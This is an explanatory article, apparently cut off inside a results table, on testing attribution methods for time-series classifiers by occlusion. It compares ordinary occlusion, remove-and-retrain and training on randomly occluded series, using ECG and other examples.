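# Testing attribution methods for time-series classifiers by occlusion, without retraining and without distribution shift

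## What the test is meant to find out

An attribution method scores each value in a model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. People use these methods because a trained neural network consists of thousands or millions of learned weights, and reading the weights does not show why the network put a particular input in a particular class. Dozens of attribution methods exist and they often disagree, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs a way to check it. A common check is occlusion, which replaces the highest-scored input values with uninformative ones and measures how far the output falls. But the output may fall simply because the network was not trained on inputs with hidden parts. To avoid this for time series, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, trained the network on series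 with randomly chosen parts hidden, so that the occluded test inputs would resemble its training data.

### One network, four explanations

A time series is a run of measurements in time order, and often several sensors record side by side. With M sensors, or channels, and T time steps, one sample X is an array of M rows and T columns. A classifier takes this array and computes one raw number z for each class. A last step, softmax, turns the raw numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and people read these as probabilities:

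S_c(X) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here c is the class in question and the sum runs over all classes. An attribution method takes the network, the sample and the class, and returns an array R of the same M × T shape as the sample. Its entry r_{m,t} is the relevance of channel m at time step t. Relevance is positive if the value there supports the class and negative if it counts against the class.

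A good running example is the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It usually has 12 signals, or leads, so M is 12. Turbé and colleagues used 6,877 ECGs, 1,857 of which had a diagnosis of right bundle branch block, a fault in the pathway that conducts the heartbeat's impulse to the right side of the heart. They reduced each recording to one average beat per lead, from 0.35 seconds before the beat's tall spike to 0.55 seconds after it, and trained networks to detect the block. One network, a Transformer (an architecture best known from language models), classified 95.7% of the test recordings correctly.

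They then explained one prediction of this Transformer with four attribution methods and got four very different maps. Shapley Value Sampling concentrated the relevance in one compact region of the signal. KernelShap gave a sparse scatter with no clear region, and DeepLift and DeepLiftShap also gave less compact maps than Shapley Value Sampling. The network and the sample were the same for all four, so the differences must come from the methods.

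Attribution methods also disagree outside heart recordings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the methods rank the inputs identically.

### Six attribution methods

Six attribution methods recur in the comparisons for time series. All six need a reference input, an uninformative input that represents the absence of whatever the sample contains, because a value's contribution can only be measured relative to something else. All six are also additive, meaning that the relevances are meant to sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the sample and the reference.

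Shapley Value Sampling is the easiest to picture. Start from the reference input, switch its values to those of the real sample one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes at each switch. A value's relevance is its average change over many random orders. Averaging over all possible orders would give the exact Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

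φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of input values that leave out value i, n is the number of values, and v(S) is the output when the values in S are real and the rest come from the reference. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from variants that model absence in other ways. Each random order takes about n runs of the network, so even a few orders require many runs when n is M × T.

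KernelShap also estimates Shapley values, but by regression. It runs the network on random mixtures of sample and reference and fits a linear model to the outputs, with one coefficient per input value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out how to weight the mixtures so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. This does not guarantee a good estimate from few mixtures. Captum, a widely used software library, draws only 25 by default, according to its *KernelShap* documentation page, which is very few for a sample with thousands of values.

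Integrated Gradients works with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly. The gradient at the sample alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x made all the difference. Their remedy is to walk in a straight line from the reference x′ to the sample x and accumulate the gradient on the way:

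relevance of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the network's output for the class, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the sample. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations approximate the integral.

GradientShap uses many references instead of one. According to Captum's documentation, it adds random noise to copies of the sample, picks a random point on the line between each copy and a reference, takes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between input and reference, and averages the results. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) treats GradientShap as another name for expected gradients, which draws its references from the training data so that nobody has to pick one.

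DeepLift runs the network on both the sample and the reference and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then passes the difference in the output back through the layers, giving each neuron a share, until every input value has one. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) designed it to need only one backward pass (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*).

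DeepLiftShap, also called DeepSHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee, who noticed that DeepLift's attributions approximate Shapley values under certain assumptions. It extends DeepLift from one reference to a distribution of references, much as GradientShap extends Integrated Gradients.

For the heart recordings, Turbé and colleagues gave Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, KernelShap and Shapley Value Sampling a single reference, the mean over samples at each time step. For GradientShap and DeepLiftShap, they used 50 random samples from the test set as the reference. So even with the network held fixed, the methods did not all use the same reference.

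Attribution methods can disagree even when they share a reference. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with reference (0, 0) and sample (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input stays the smaller one all along the straight line from reference to sample, whereas the Shapley value gives each input one half. Neither answer is wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines contribution in its own way. If they are right, no test can identify a single correct map. A test can still find out something narrower and more useful, namely whether the network's output depends on the values that a method ranks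 highest.

### The data, the network and the expert

Discussions of attribution often conflate three questions: which time steps carry information about the class, which steps a given network uses, and which steps an expert would point to.

In the ECG example, cardiologists' criteria for right bundle branch block involve several leads, so the relevant information is spread across them and an expert would look at more than one. But the Transformer, judging by its Shapley map, relied almost entirely on a single lead. Training rewards correct classification, so if one lead is enough for that, nothing pushes the network to use the others. A hospital would still want to know this, because noise in that lead could upset the network's prediction, while a cardiologist could rely on the other leads.

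However, the single-lead finding itself comes from an attribution method. It is only as reliable as the Shapley map, so the map needs to be tested.

Faithfulness is how well the relevance reflects what the network uses, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. The Shapley map is plausible because, as Turbé and colleagues observe, the region it highlights matches a feature of the signal that cardiologists look for. This match doesn't show that the map is faithful, although early evaluations of attribution methods treated plausibility as evidence that a map was right. Lundberg and Lee, for instance, counted closer agreement with human intuition in user studies among the merits of their methods.

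The inference fails because the network may have learned something other than what the expert knows. Suppose a network detects the block from an artefact that one hospital's machines leave in the recording. A cardiologist would reject a faithful map because it would highlight the artefact, but would accept an unfaithful map that happened to highlight the right part of the heartbeat. The problem can also arise when the network has no fault. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss tests that measure how much relevance falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object in a photograph. In one of their examples, a picture of a cabbage butterfly, some relevance fell on the leaf, which may well have helped the network recognize the butterfly.

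A map can also look right without depending on the network. Turbé and colleagues cite *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, for evidence that some attribution methods produced maps that appealed to experts but were independent of the model. A doctor can learn something about the heartbeat from such a map, but not how the network uses it. Turbé and colleagues also cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who wrote about language models in 2020, for the position that a test of faithfulness should not depend on human judgement. That seems right, so the evidence has to come from the network's behaviour.

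### Hiding steps and watching the output

Occlusion gets at that behaviour directly. If the network uses certain values, its output should change when somebody takes them away.

Suppose a network gives a recording a 0.90 probability of right bundle branch block (the numbers are invented). If we replace the 50 values that map A ranks highest with random noise, the probability drops to 0.30. If we instead replace the 50 values that map B ranks highest in the original recording, it drops only to 0.80, and if we replace 50 values chosen at random, it drops to 0.78. This shows, without a cardiologist's judgment, that map A identifies values the network depends on for this recording and that map B does no better than a random ranking.

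The noise in this example is the replacement value, which is different from the reference input. The attribution method needs the reference to compute relevance. The test uses the replacement value only afterwards, to hide the parts of the input that the method has ranked. Turbé and colleagues used averages and real samples as references and random noise as the replacement.

An occlusion test hides larger and larger groups of values and tracks the output, because hiding one value at a time can miss values that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small two-input network whose output reaches its maximum as soon as either input is on. When both are on, hiding only one changes nothing, but hiding both makes the output drop sharply. Neighbouring time steps in a heartbeat are likely to duplicate each other in much the same way.

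The test still cannot settle some disputes between attribution methods. In the example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, hiding either input with a zero changes the output from 1 to 0. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the Integrated Gradients ranking, which puts one input first, over the Shapley value's tie.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised the deeper objection that no empirical test they could think of could separate three possible causes of a bad result: artefacts from altering the input, a misbehaving network and a misbehaving attribution method. They therefore turned from experiments to axioms, which are properties that a method should provably have. The misbehaving network is the least worrying of these causes. A test of faithfulness is meant to find what the network uses, whether or not using it is sensible, and a network that relies on an artefact should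 lose confidence when the artefact disappears. Artefacts from altering the input are more worrying because they can lower the output for reasons unrelated to lost information.

A sound occlusion test therefore has to meet two conditions. It must test the same network that the maps explain, since a different network may use different time steps even if it solves the task equally well. It must also give the network inputs it can handle, so that a fall in the output reflects the loss of information in the hidden values rather than the effect of unfamiliar gaps in the series. Ordinary occlusion meets only the first condition, and retraining a new network on the occluded data meets only the second.

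## Why ordinary occlusion and remove-and-retrain both mislead

### Occluding an ordinary trained network

The usual occlusion test comes from work on photographs. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare attribution maps by the network's behaviour and not by how sensible they looked. They took networks that other researchers had trained, left them unchanged, and divided each image into blocks of 9 × 9 pixels. They then replaced the blocks with random values, starting with the most relevant block, and recorded the output for the predicted class after each replacement. Their score is the average fall:

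AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

f(x⁽⁰⁾) is the output for the intact image, f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the output after k blocks are hidden, L is the total number of blocks hidden, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", is large if the output falls early, so a good ranking should give a higher AOPC than a random one. Samek and colleagues hid 100 blocks, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the random values.

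Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the layers, scored highest on all three. Sensitivity maps, which use the size of the gradient, did worse than a random ranking on one of them, SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggested that the gradients were unreliable on SUN397 images because the network was trained on a different collection. The same concern applies to the test itself, because the training data also contained no photographs with blocks of random noise.

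Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) applied the test to time series in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (XAI stands for explainable AI). On each of ten datasets, they trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, and a recurrent network, which reads the series step by step. If a dataset's paper supplied its own architecture, they used that too. They then altered the time steps whose relevance exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, and measured how much accuracy fell.

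They made the alteration in four ways. They set each chosen step to zero, or replaced its value with the maximum minus the value, which they call the inverse. They also reversed a short stretch of the series starting at the chosen step, or replaced the stretch with its own mean. As a control, they altered the same number of steps at random positions. For the convolutional network, the normalized loss of accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was as follows:

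| Ranking | Zero | Inverse | Reversed stretch | Mean of stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepLift | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Every method beat the random ranking when the replacement value was the mean, but with inverse values the random ranking scored 0.45, level with DeepLift and ahead of LRP. Lost information can hardly explain this, because anyone who knows the maximum can convert an inverse value back into the original. Setting random steps to zero does destroy information, but it lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.17. So something else about the altered series must have lowered the accuracy.

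Schlegel and colleagues called their results preliminary. They preferred the two alterations that change whole stretches of the series because they saw how much random alterations could hurt the classifier's performance. Tests of this kind stayed in use. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Keim, 2023) concluded from three time-series datasets that perturbations can be an effective way to evaluate attributions.

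### How an unfamiliar input lowers the output

Suppose one filter in a convolutional network computes the difference between neighbouring values, x_t − x_{t−1}, and the training series are so smooth that this difference always lies between −0.05 and 0.05 (all numbers in this example are invented). The later layers have then learned to respond only to filter outputs in that range.

If we now replace 20 steps with white noise, meaning independent random values, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two neighbouring noise values has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. This is 14 times the largest difference in the training data, and nothing in training determined how the later layers should respond to it. They still multiply it by their weights, and the result can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the series. If steep slopes count towards another class, the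 noise pushes the output strongly towards that class, and the probability of the original class falls because the probabilities add up to 1. It would fall even if the 20 replaced steps had contributed nothing to the original prediction.

A flat line is constant inside, but it can create large jumps at its ends. If the signal stands at 0.8 and the replacement value is 0, the series jumps by 0.8 at each end, 16 times the largest difference between consecutive values in the training data. Many convolutional networks also pass on only the largest filter output in a stretch of the series (max pooling), so the output from a single jump can displace all the others in that stretch. A flat line can also have a meaning of its own. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a zero could indicate an anomaly in some time series.

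A comparison with a random ranking would still be fair if this affected all rankings equally. But the number of jumps depends on where the hidden steps lie. Hiding fifty neighbouring steps makes one gap with two ends, while hiding fifty isolated steps makes fifty gaps with a hundred ends. Suppose that hiding the steps chosen by a faithful, compact map lowers the probability by 0.30 through lost information and by 0.02 through artefacts, while a random ranking lowers it by 0.05 and 0.40. The random ranking then scores better, with a total drop of 0.45 against 0.32. The two effects don't add up so neatly in real networks, but an error in this direction is plausible. In the heart example, KernelShap's scattered map would create many more jumps than the compact Shapley map, and could score better for that reason alone.

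Repeating the test with fresh noise, as Samek and colleagues did, doesn't remove the distribution shift. Averaging the results reduces the effect of any single draw, but every draw still puts noise where the training data had a signal.

### Evidence that the effect is real

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the fall can be. They trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and it classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information the task requires.

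Distribution shift may not account for the whole 63-point gap, because the comparison involves two different networks. Retraining makes images with missing pixels familiar, but it also lets the new network learn to use pixels that the original ignored. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. It shows that a large fall without retraining does not necessarily mean information was lost, but it does not show how much of the fall came from the shift.

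Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) give more direct evidence in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the altered photographs to a ResNet-50. Its predictions drifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image gone, most of the wrong predictions had little to do with what remained. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. It persisted when they used the average colour or random colours instead of black. Blurring the patches reduced it, but a blurred patch still carries some of the information it is supposed to hide.

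Jain and colleagues also showed that this can prevent an occlusion test from distinguishing a network's own attribution maps from random ones. They used LIME, an attribution method that hides random regions of an image many times and fits a linear model to the outputs. They ranked patches at random and by the LIME maps for three networks: the ResNet-50 being tested, a copy with a different random start, and a different architecture. For each ranking, they hid the top-ranked patches and counted how often the ResNet-50's prediction changed. The rate was about the same for all four rankings.

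When the ResNet-50 was trained with a random half of the patches removed, its own LIME maps did better than the other three. This fits the view that unfamiliar gaps had obscured a real difference between the rankings. However, LIME also hides regions to compute relevance, so the new training may have improved the maps as well as the test.

The bias also depends on the architecture. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and can process any number of them, so Jain and colleagues could drop the hidden patches instead of replacing their pixels. The Transformer's predictions then mostly stayed the same, and training it with missing patches changed its behaviour little. Even when they blacked out the patches, the Transformer was less affected than the ResNet. All these experiments used images, so we don't know how strong the bias is in a network that classifies heartbeats. But one-dimensional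 convolutional networks slide filters over their input as the ResNet does, and the inverse-value result of Schlegel and colleagues is what missingness bias would look like in a time series.

### What exactly is wrong with an unfamiliar input?

Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was removed or because the distribution shifted. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that for one fixed network, the change in output was unambiguously caused by replacing the values, and that a network trained on data that included such occluded inputs would be a different network.

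They do think such inputs are a problem, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but the response to an out-of-distribution input depends partly on factors not learned from data, such as the random starting weights. Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To test it, we replace the word with a special mask symbol. The training examples never included that symbol, so the output for it depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings, and so does any relevance or test score computed from that output.

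Hase and colleagues' argument seems better to me than a simple appeal to distribution shift, because they explain what the user loses. But it does not resolve Hooker and colleagues' concern. A user who sees the output fall wants to know whether the hidden values mattered to the original prediction, and a fall caused by the starting weights does not show this.

To show that this matters for test scores, Hase and colleagues trained some text classifiers normally and others on a mixture of intact texts and copies with most of the words removed at random. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words randomly removed. It also changed the explanations' scores on one measure, the fall in confidence after removing the words that an explanation marks as important. For explanations found by random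 search, this fall was smaller on every dataset for the classifiers trained on the mixture, by up to 24.16 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs, because it is easier to find some set of words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme.

### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by retraining, and called their procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

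1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every input in the training set and the test set.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked 10% of the values with the average.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.
5. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the values, and for every other attribution method.

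The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the attribution method has found the values that hold the information. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Food 101 and Birdsnap, with 18 variants of attribution methods. They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, 2,700 networks in total.

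Some popular methods did worse than a random ranking. On Food 101, a network trained on intact images reached 84.54% accuracy. Networks retrained with a random 90% of the pixels replaced reached 68.37%. With the top 90% according to Integrated Gradients replaced, they reached 80.87%, so Integrated Gradients was much worse than chance at finding informative pixels. Plain gradients (78.36%) and guided backprop (75.69%), a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals during the backward pass, also did worse than chance. Hooker and colleagues write that all three methods did worse than chance on every dataset and at every fraction, but their figures show guided backprop slightly ahead of chance on Food 101 and Birdsnap when only 10% of the pixels were replaced.

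Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Applied to plain gradients, they lowered the accuracy on Food 101 to 8.34% and 15.69%, respectively.

Part of the difference comes from ranking pixels by signed relevance. This puts strongly negative values at the bottom, so those pixels are removed last, although they may be informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared the relevances before ranking, the three simple methods did slightly better than chance. The result that Integrated Gradients is worse than random therefore depends partly on how they turned its maps into rankings.

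### The retrained network may use other steps

Turbé and colleagues object that remove-and-retrain tests the wrong network. They cite a 2020 study by Hacohen and colleagues for the claim that separately trained networks resemble each other only if their training data come from the same distribution. Remove-and-retrain changes the distribution, so the new network may not use the same time steps as the original.

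This can reverse a verdict, as an invented example shows. Each series has 200 steps and two informative segments, A (steps 41 to 60) and B (steps 141 to 160). Both segments contain an upward bump in class 1 and a downward bump in class 2, and everything else is noise. Either segment is enough to classify a series perfectly, but the original network uses only A.

Consider two maps. The faithful map gives high relevance to A and none to anything else, so the order of the other steps is arbitrary. The unfaithful map gives high relevance to both A and B. We hide 40 steps, a fifth of the series:

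| Map | Hidden steps | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | All of A and 20 arbitrary others, about 2 of them in B | Close to 100%, using B |
| Unfaithful | All of A and all of B | 50%, or chance |

Remove-and-retrain ranks the unfaithful map higher, even though hiding B in the original network's input does not change its output, provided the network can handle the gap. The same problem could arise with the heart recordings, where several leads carry signs of the block but the Transformer seemed to rely on one. If we hid that lead and retrained, the new network could learn the diagnosis from the others.

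Hooker and colleagues knew that the network they test is not the original one. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not drop, the inputs may have been redundant. They expect a sharp drop once the last redundant copy is removed, so they test removing several fractions of the inputs. In the example, however, the sharp drop comes early for the unfaithful map and late for the faithful one. The drop shows that A and B duplicate each other, but not which of them the original network used.

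Their own artificial data illustrate the objection even better. Each sample has 16 features, of which four carry the class:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10, with the class given by whether z > 0

The quantities z, η and ε are random, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, and a is zero except in its first four places. To test the worst possible ranking, Hooker and colleagues first hid the twelve features without class information. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly. Retrained models lost none until 75% of the features were hidden and the informative ones started to disappear. Hooker and colleagues concluded that testing without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

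But the formula shows that the original model uses the twelve features. The noise η enters all 16 features and is about ten times as strong as the signal z. The twelve features let the model estimate η and subtract it, so a linear model gives them nonzero weights. Hiding them disrupts the subtraction and lowers accuracy, so ordinary occlusion is right that the original model used them. A retrained model can do without them because it can cancel η by comparing the four informative features with one another, so remove-and-retrain is right that the class information is in those four.

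How often this matters depends on how redundant the data are. Images are very redundant, as the 63.53% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels shows, and neighbouring steps in a smooth time series are likely to be too. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. A retrained network can fill scattered gaps using neighbouring pixels, but it can't make up for a missing object. The success of these two methods may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly they clear a region, whether or not the original network used all of it.

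### The gaps can reveal the class

A retrained network can also learn from the position of the gaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this in passing, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analyzed it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their example, the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the test hides it. The hidden area is on the left for one class and on the right for the other, so a retrained network can classify the image by the position of the gap. Its accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad score. The same would happen with time series in which a spike comes early in one class and late in the other.

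Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the pattern of hidden positions, and x′ the occluded input. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information that the occluded input carries about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining values once we know the pattern, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the pattern itself. The last term is the information the pattern would still add if we already knew the occluded input.

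In the left-right example with two equally likely classes, the pattern determines the class, so I(C; M) is 1 bit. If the object was the only clue, the remaining values add nothing and the first term is zero. Filling the gap with a fixed, recognizable value makes the pattern visible in x′, so the pattern adds nothing beyond x′ and the last term is also zero. The total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling makes the gap undetectable, the last term becomes 1 bit and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

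Rong and colleagues replace hidden pixels by noisy linear imputation, which makes the gaps hard to detect. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". In their experiments, rankings of attribution methods became more consistent between top-first and bottom-first occlusion. They could also skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which saved up to 99% of the computation.

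The leak is therefore a real flaw in remove-and-retrain, but a better filling may not remove every effect of the gaps' shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that smoothing or max pooling attribution maps before the test improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons, although such processing cannot add information about the network. This suggests that ROAD scores still depend on whether a map is smooth or scattered. It does not prove that the better scores were unjustified, because smoothing might make a ranking more accurate by averaging out noise.

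Random gaps avoid the leak more simply, because their positions are unrelated to the class. In ROAR, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest. The difference is easy to miss because Jain and colleagues describe ROAR as training on images with random pixels blacked out, which is random-occlusion training.

### Cost, and what retraining is good for

Remove-and-retrain needs a separate training for each combination of attribution method, fraction and repetition. Comparing six methods at five fractions with five repetitions takes 150 trainings for one architecture and one dataset, and each further method adds 25. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five fractions with three repetitions, which takes 120 trainings. This was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, which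 has much smaller images. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that rate, the 900 ImageNet trainings in the study by Hooker and colleagues would take about two years on the same hardware.

The objection is weaker for time series, because many of the networks are small and train quickly. But remove-and-retrain also needs an attribution map for every training sample, while an ordinary occlusion test needs maps only for the samples in the test. Shapley Value Sampling with 25 random orders runs the network about 50,000 times to map one series of 2,000 values, so mapping 5,000 training series would take about 250 million runs before the first retraining.

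Cheaper computers would solve the cost problem, and better fillings would reduce the leak, but neither would make the retrained network the same as the original. That matters only if the question is about the original network. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR in its own experiments, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset. Some users need to know about the dataset. For example, a hospital that plans to record fewer leads needs to know whether any network could still make the diagnosis without the missing ones, regardless of which leads the present network relies on. Retraining is the natural way to find out. It is also safer here than in a comparison of attribution methods, because the hospital would drop the same leads for every patient, and a gap that is the same in every recording cannot reveal the class.

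## Training the network on randomly occluded series

Turbé and colleagues trained networks to cope with gaps before the occlusion test by replacing random parts of the training series with noise. The positions of these gaps do not depend on any attribution method's ranking, so the same network can be used to test every method. They needed nine trained networks, one for each combination of three architectures and three datasets, whereas remove-and-retrain with six methods, five fractions and five repetitions would have needed 1,350.

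### The procedure

Start by scaling the series so that their values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network then trains in batches, which are small groups of series, and updates its weights after each one. For every batch, draw two random numbers:

γ ~ U(0, 0.8)
β ~ U(1, 7)

Here γ is the fraction of the series to hide, β is the length of each hidden block in time steps, and U(a, b) means all values between a and b are equally likely. Training replaces the values in the hidden blocks with independent draws from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The labels stay the same, so a recording with right bundle branch block keeps that label however much of it is replaced by noise. The occlusion test later fills hidden values with noise from the same distribution.

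In pseudocode:

```
scale the series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1

for each batch:
    gamma = random number between 0 and 0.8
    beta  = random whole number from 1 to 7
    for each series in the batch:
        for each channel:
            cut the channel into consecutive blocks of beta steps,
                beginning at a random offset
            choose a fraction gamma of the blocks at random
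            replace every value in them with a new draw from N(0, 1)
    update the network using the altered series and the original labels
```

The ranges, the noise and the draw per batch come from Turbé and colleagues. Their article does not specify how to place the blocks, or whether a block covers one channel or all of them. The pseudocode treats the channels separately because the test also hides individual values, each belonging to one channel and one time step. For an exact replication, these details can be taken from InterpretTime, the code library published with the article. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) have since analysed InterpretTime as an evaluation method in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*.

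Cutting the channel into blocks before choosing which to hide keeps the hidden blocks from overlapping. If γT/β starting points were instead drawn independently, where T is the length of the series, and a block placed at each, some blocks would overlap and the hidden fraction would be only about 1 − e^(−γ). With γ at 0.8, this would hide 55% of the series instead of 80%, so the network would never train on the heaviest occlusion that may occur in the test.

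Drawing γ once per batch can also cause a mismatch between training and testing in networks with batch normalization, such as the recurrent networks in this study. During training, a batch normalization layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. Because all series in a batch are equally occluded, a heavily occluded series is rescaled using statistics from other heavily occluded series. In the test, the layer instead uses averages collected over many training batches, which had different levels of occlusion. Drawing γ separately for each series is a simple way to avoid this problem.

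### What the network learns from the gaps

In the smooth training series, the filter that computes the difference between neighbouring values produced only small outputs. When the network is trained on randomly occluded series, large differences occur in almost every batch. They occur equally often in both classes, so a network that treats them as evidence for one class makes more mistakes. Training therefore pushes the later layers to give them little weight.

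The network can easily distinguish a block of noise from real heartbeats, which are much smoother. This does no harm here, because the position of a random gap carries no information about the class. It even helps, because the network can then ignore the noise.

A series that is 80% noise keeps its label during training, even though the remaining 20% may not contain enough information to identify the class. This works because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when the classifier's output equals the probability of the class given what is visible. If nothing informative is left, the best output is the share of the class in the training data, which is about 27% for right bundle branch block. An ordinary network isn't trained to do this and may give any output for a series full of noise. A network trained on occluded series only approximates the ideal, but a fall in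 its output more clearly means that the visible part of the series now supports the class less.

### Why blocks, why 80% and why this noise

Turbé and colleagues modelled the procedure on data augmentation for images, which means training a network on altered copies of its data. Random cropping, for example, shows the network only part of each picture, which tends to make it more accurate and robust. Turbé and colleagues wanted the training series to have the same distribution as the series in the test, rather than to improve accuracy.

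The blocks resemble DropBlock, a 2018 technique for convolutional networks that switches off connected regions of a layer's output instead of scattered single values. A network can fill scattered gaps from neighbouring values, so training only on isolated gaps would not prepare it for the longer gaps that appear when an attribution method ranks several neighbouring steps highly. Turbé and colleagues chose a range of 1 to 7 for the block length β, based on how many consecutive time steps in their datasets' relevance maps had a relevance above the median of the positive relevances.

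They chose the upper limit for γ in a similar way. Their test hides only values with positive relevance, and its last step hides all of them. Positive relevance rarely covered more than 80% of a sample, so a training range up to 0.8 includes nearly all the amounts the test can hide. In the few samples above this limit, the last steps of the test hide a larger share of the series than training did.

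Both limits thus depend on attribution maps, although the positions of the gaps do not. This dependence is much weaker than in remove-and-retrain, but it means that the settings suit the six methods in the study and may not suit others. Anyone who adds a seventh should check how long its runs of high relevance are and how much of the series has positive relevance.

The noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the normalized data, so individual noise values mostly fall within the range of real ones. A constant such as zero would too, but a flat line is more likely than independent noise to look like a meaningful signal, at least in smooth data.

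### How accurate the trained networks are

Turbé and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a Transformer and a Bi-LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads the series in both directions. Besides the heart recordings, they used FordA, a public dataset of single-channel recordings from a car subsystem in which the task is to detect an anomaly, and a synthetic dataset that they made themselves. Turbé and colleagues report these accuracies on the test sets:

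| Network | Synthetic | ECG | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.770 |
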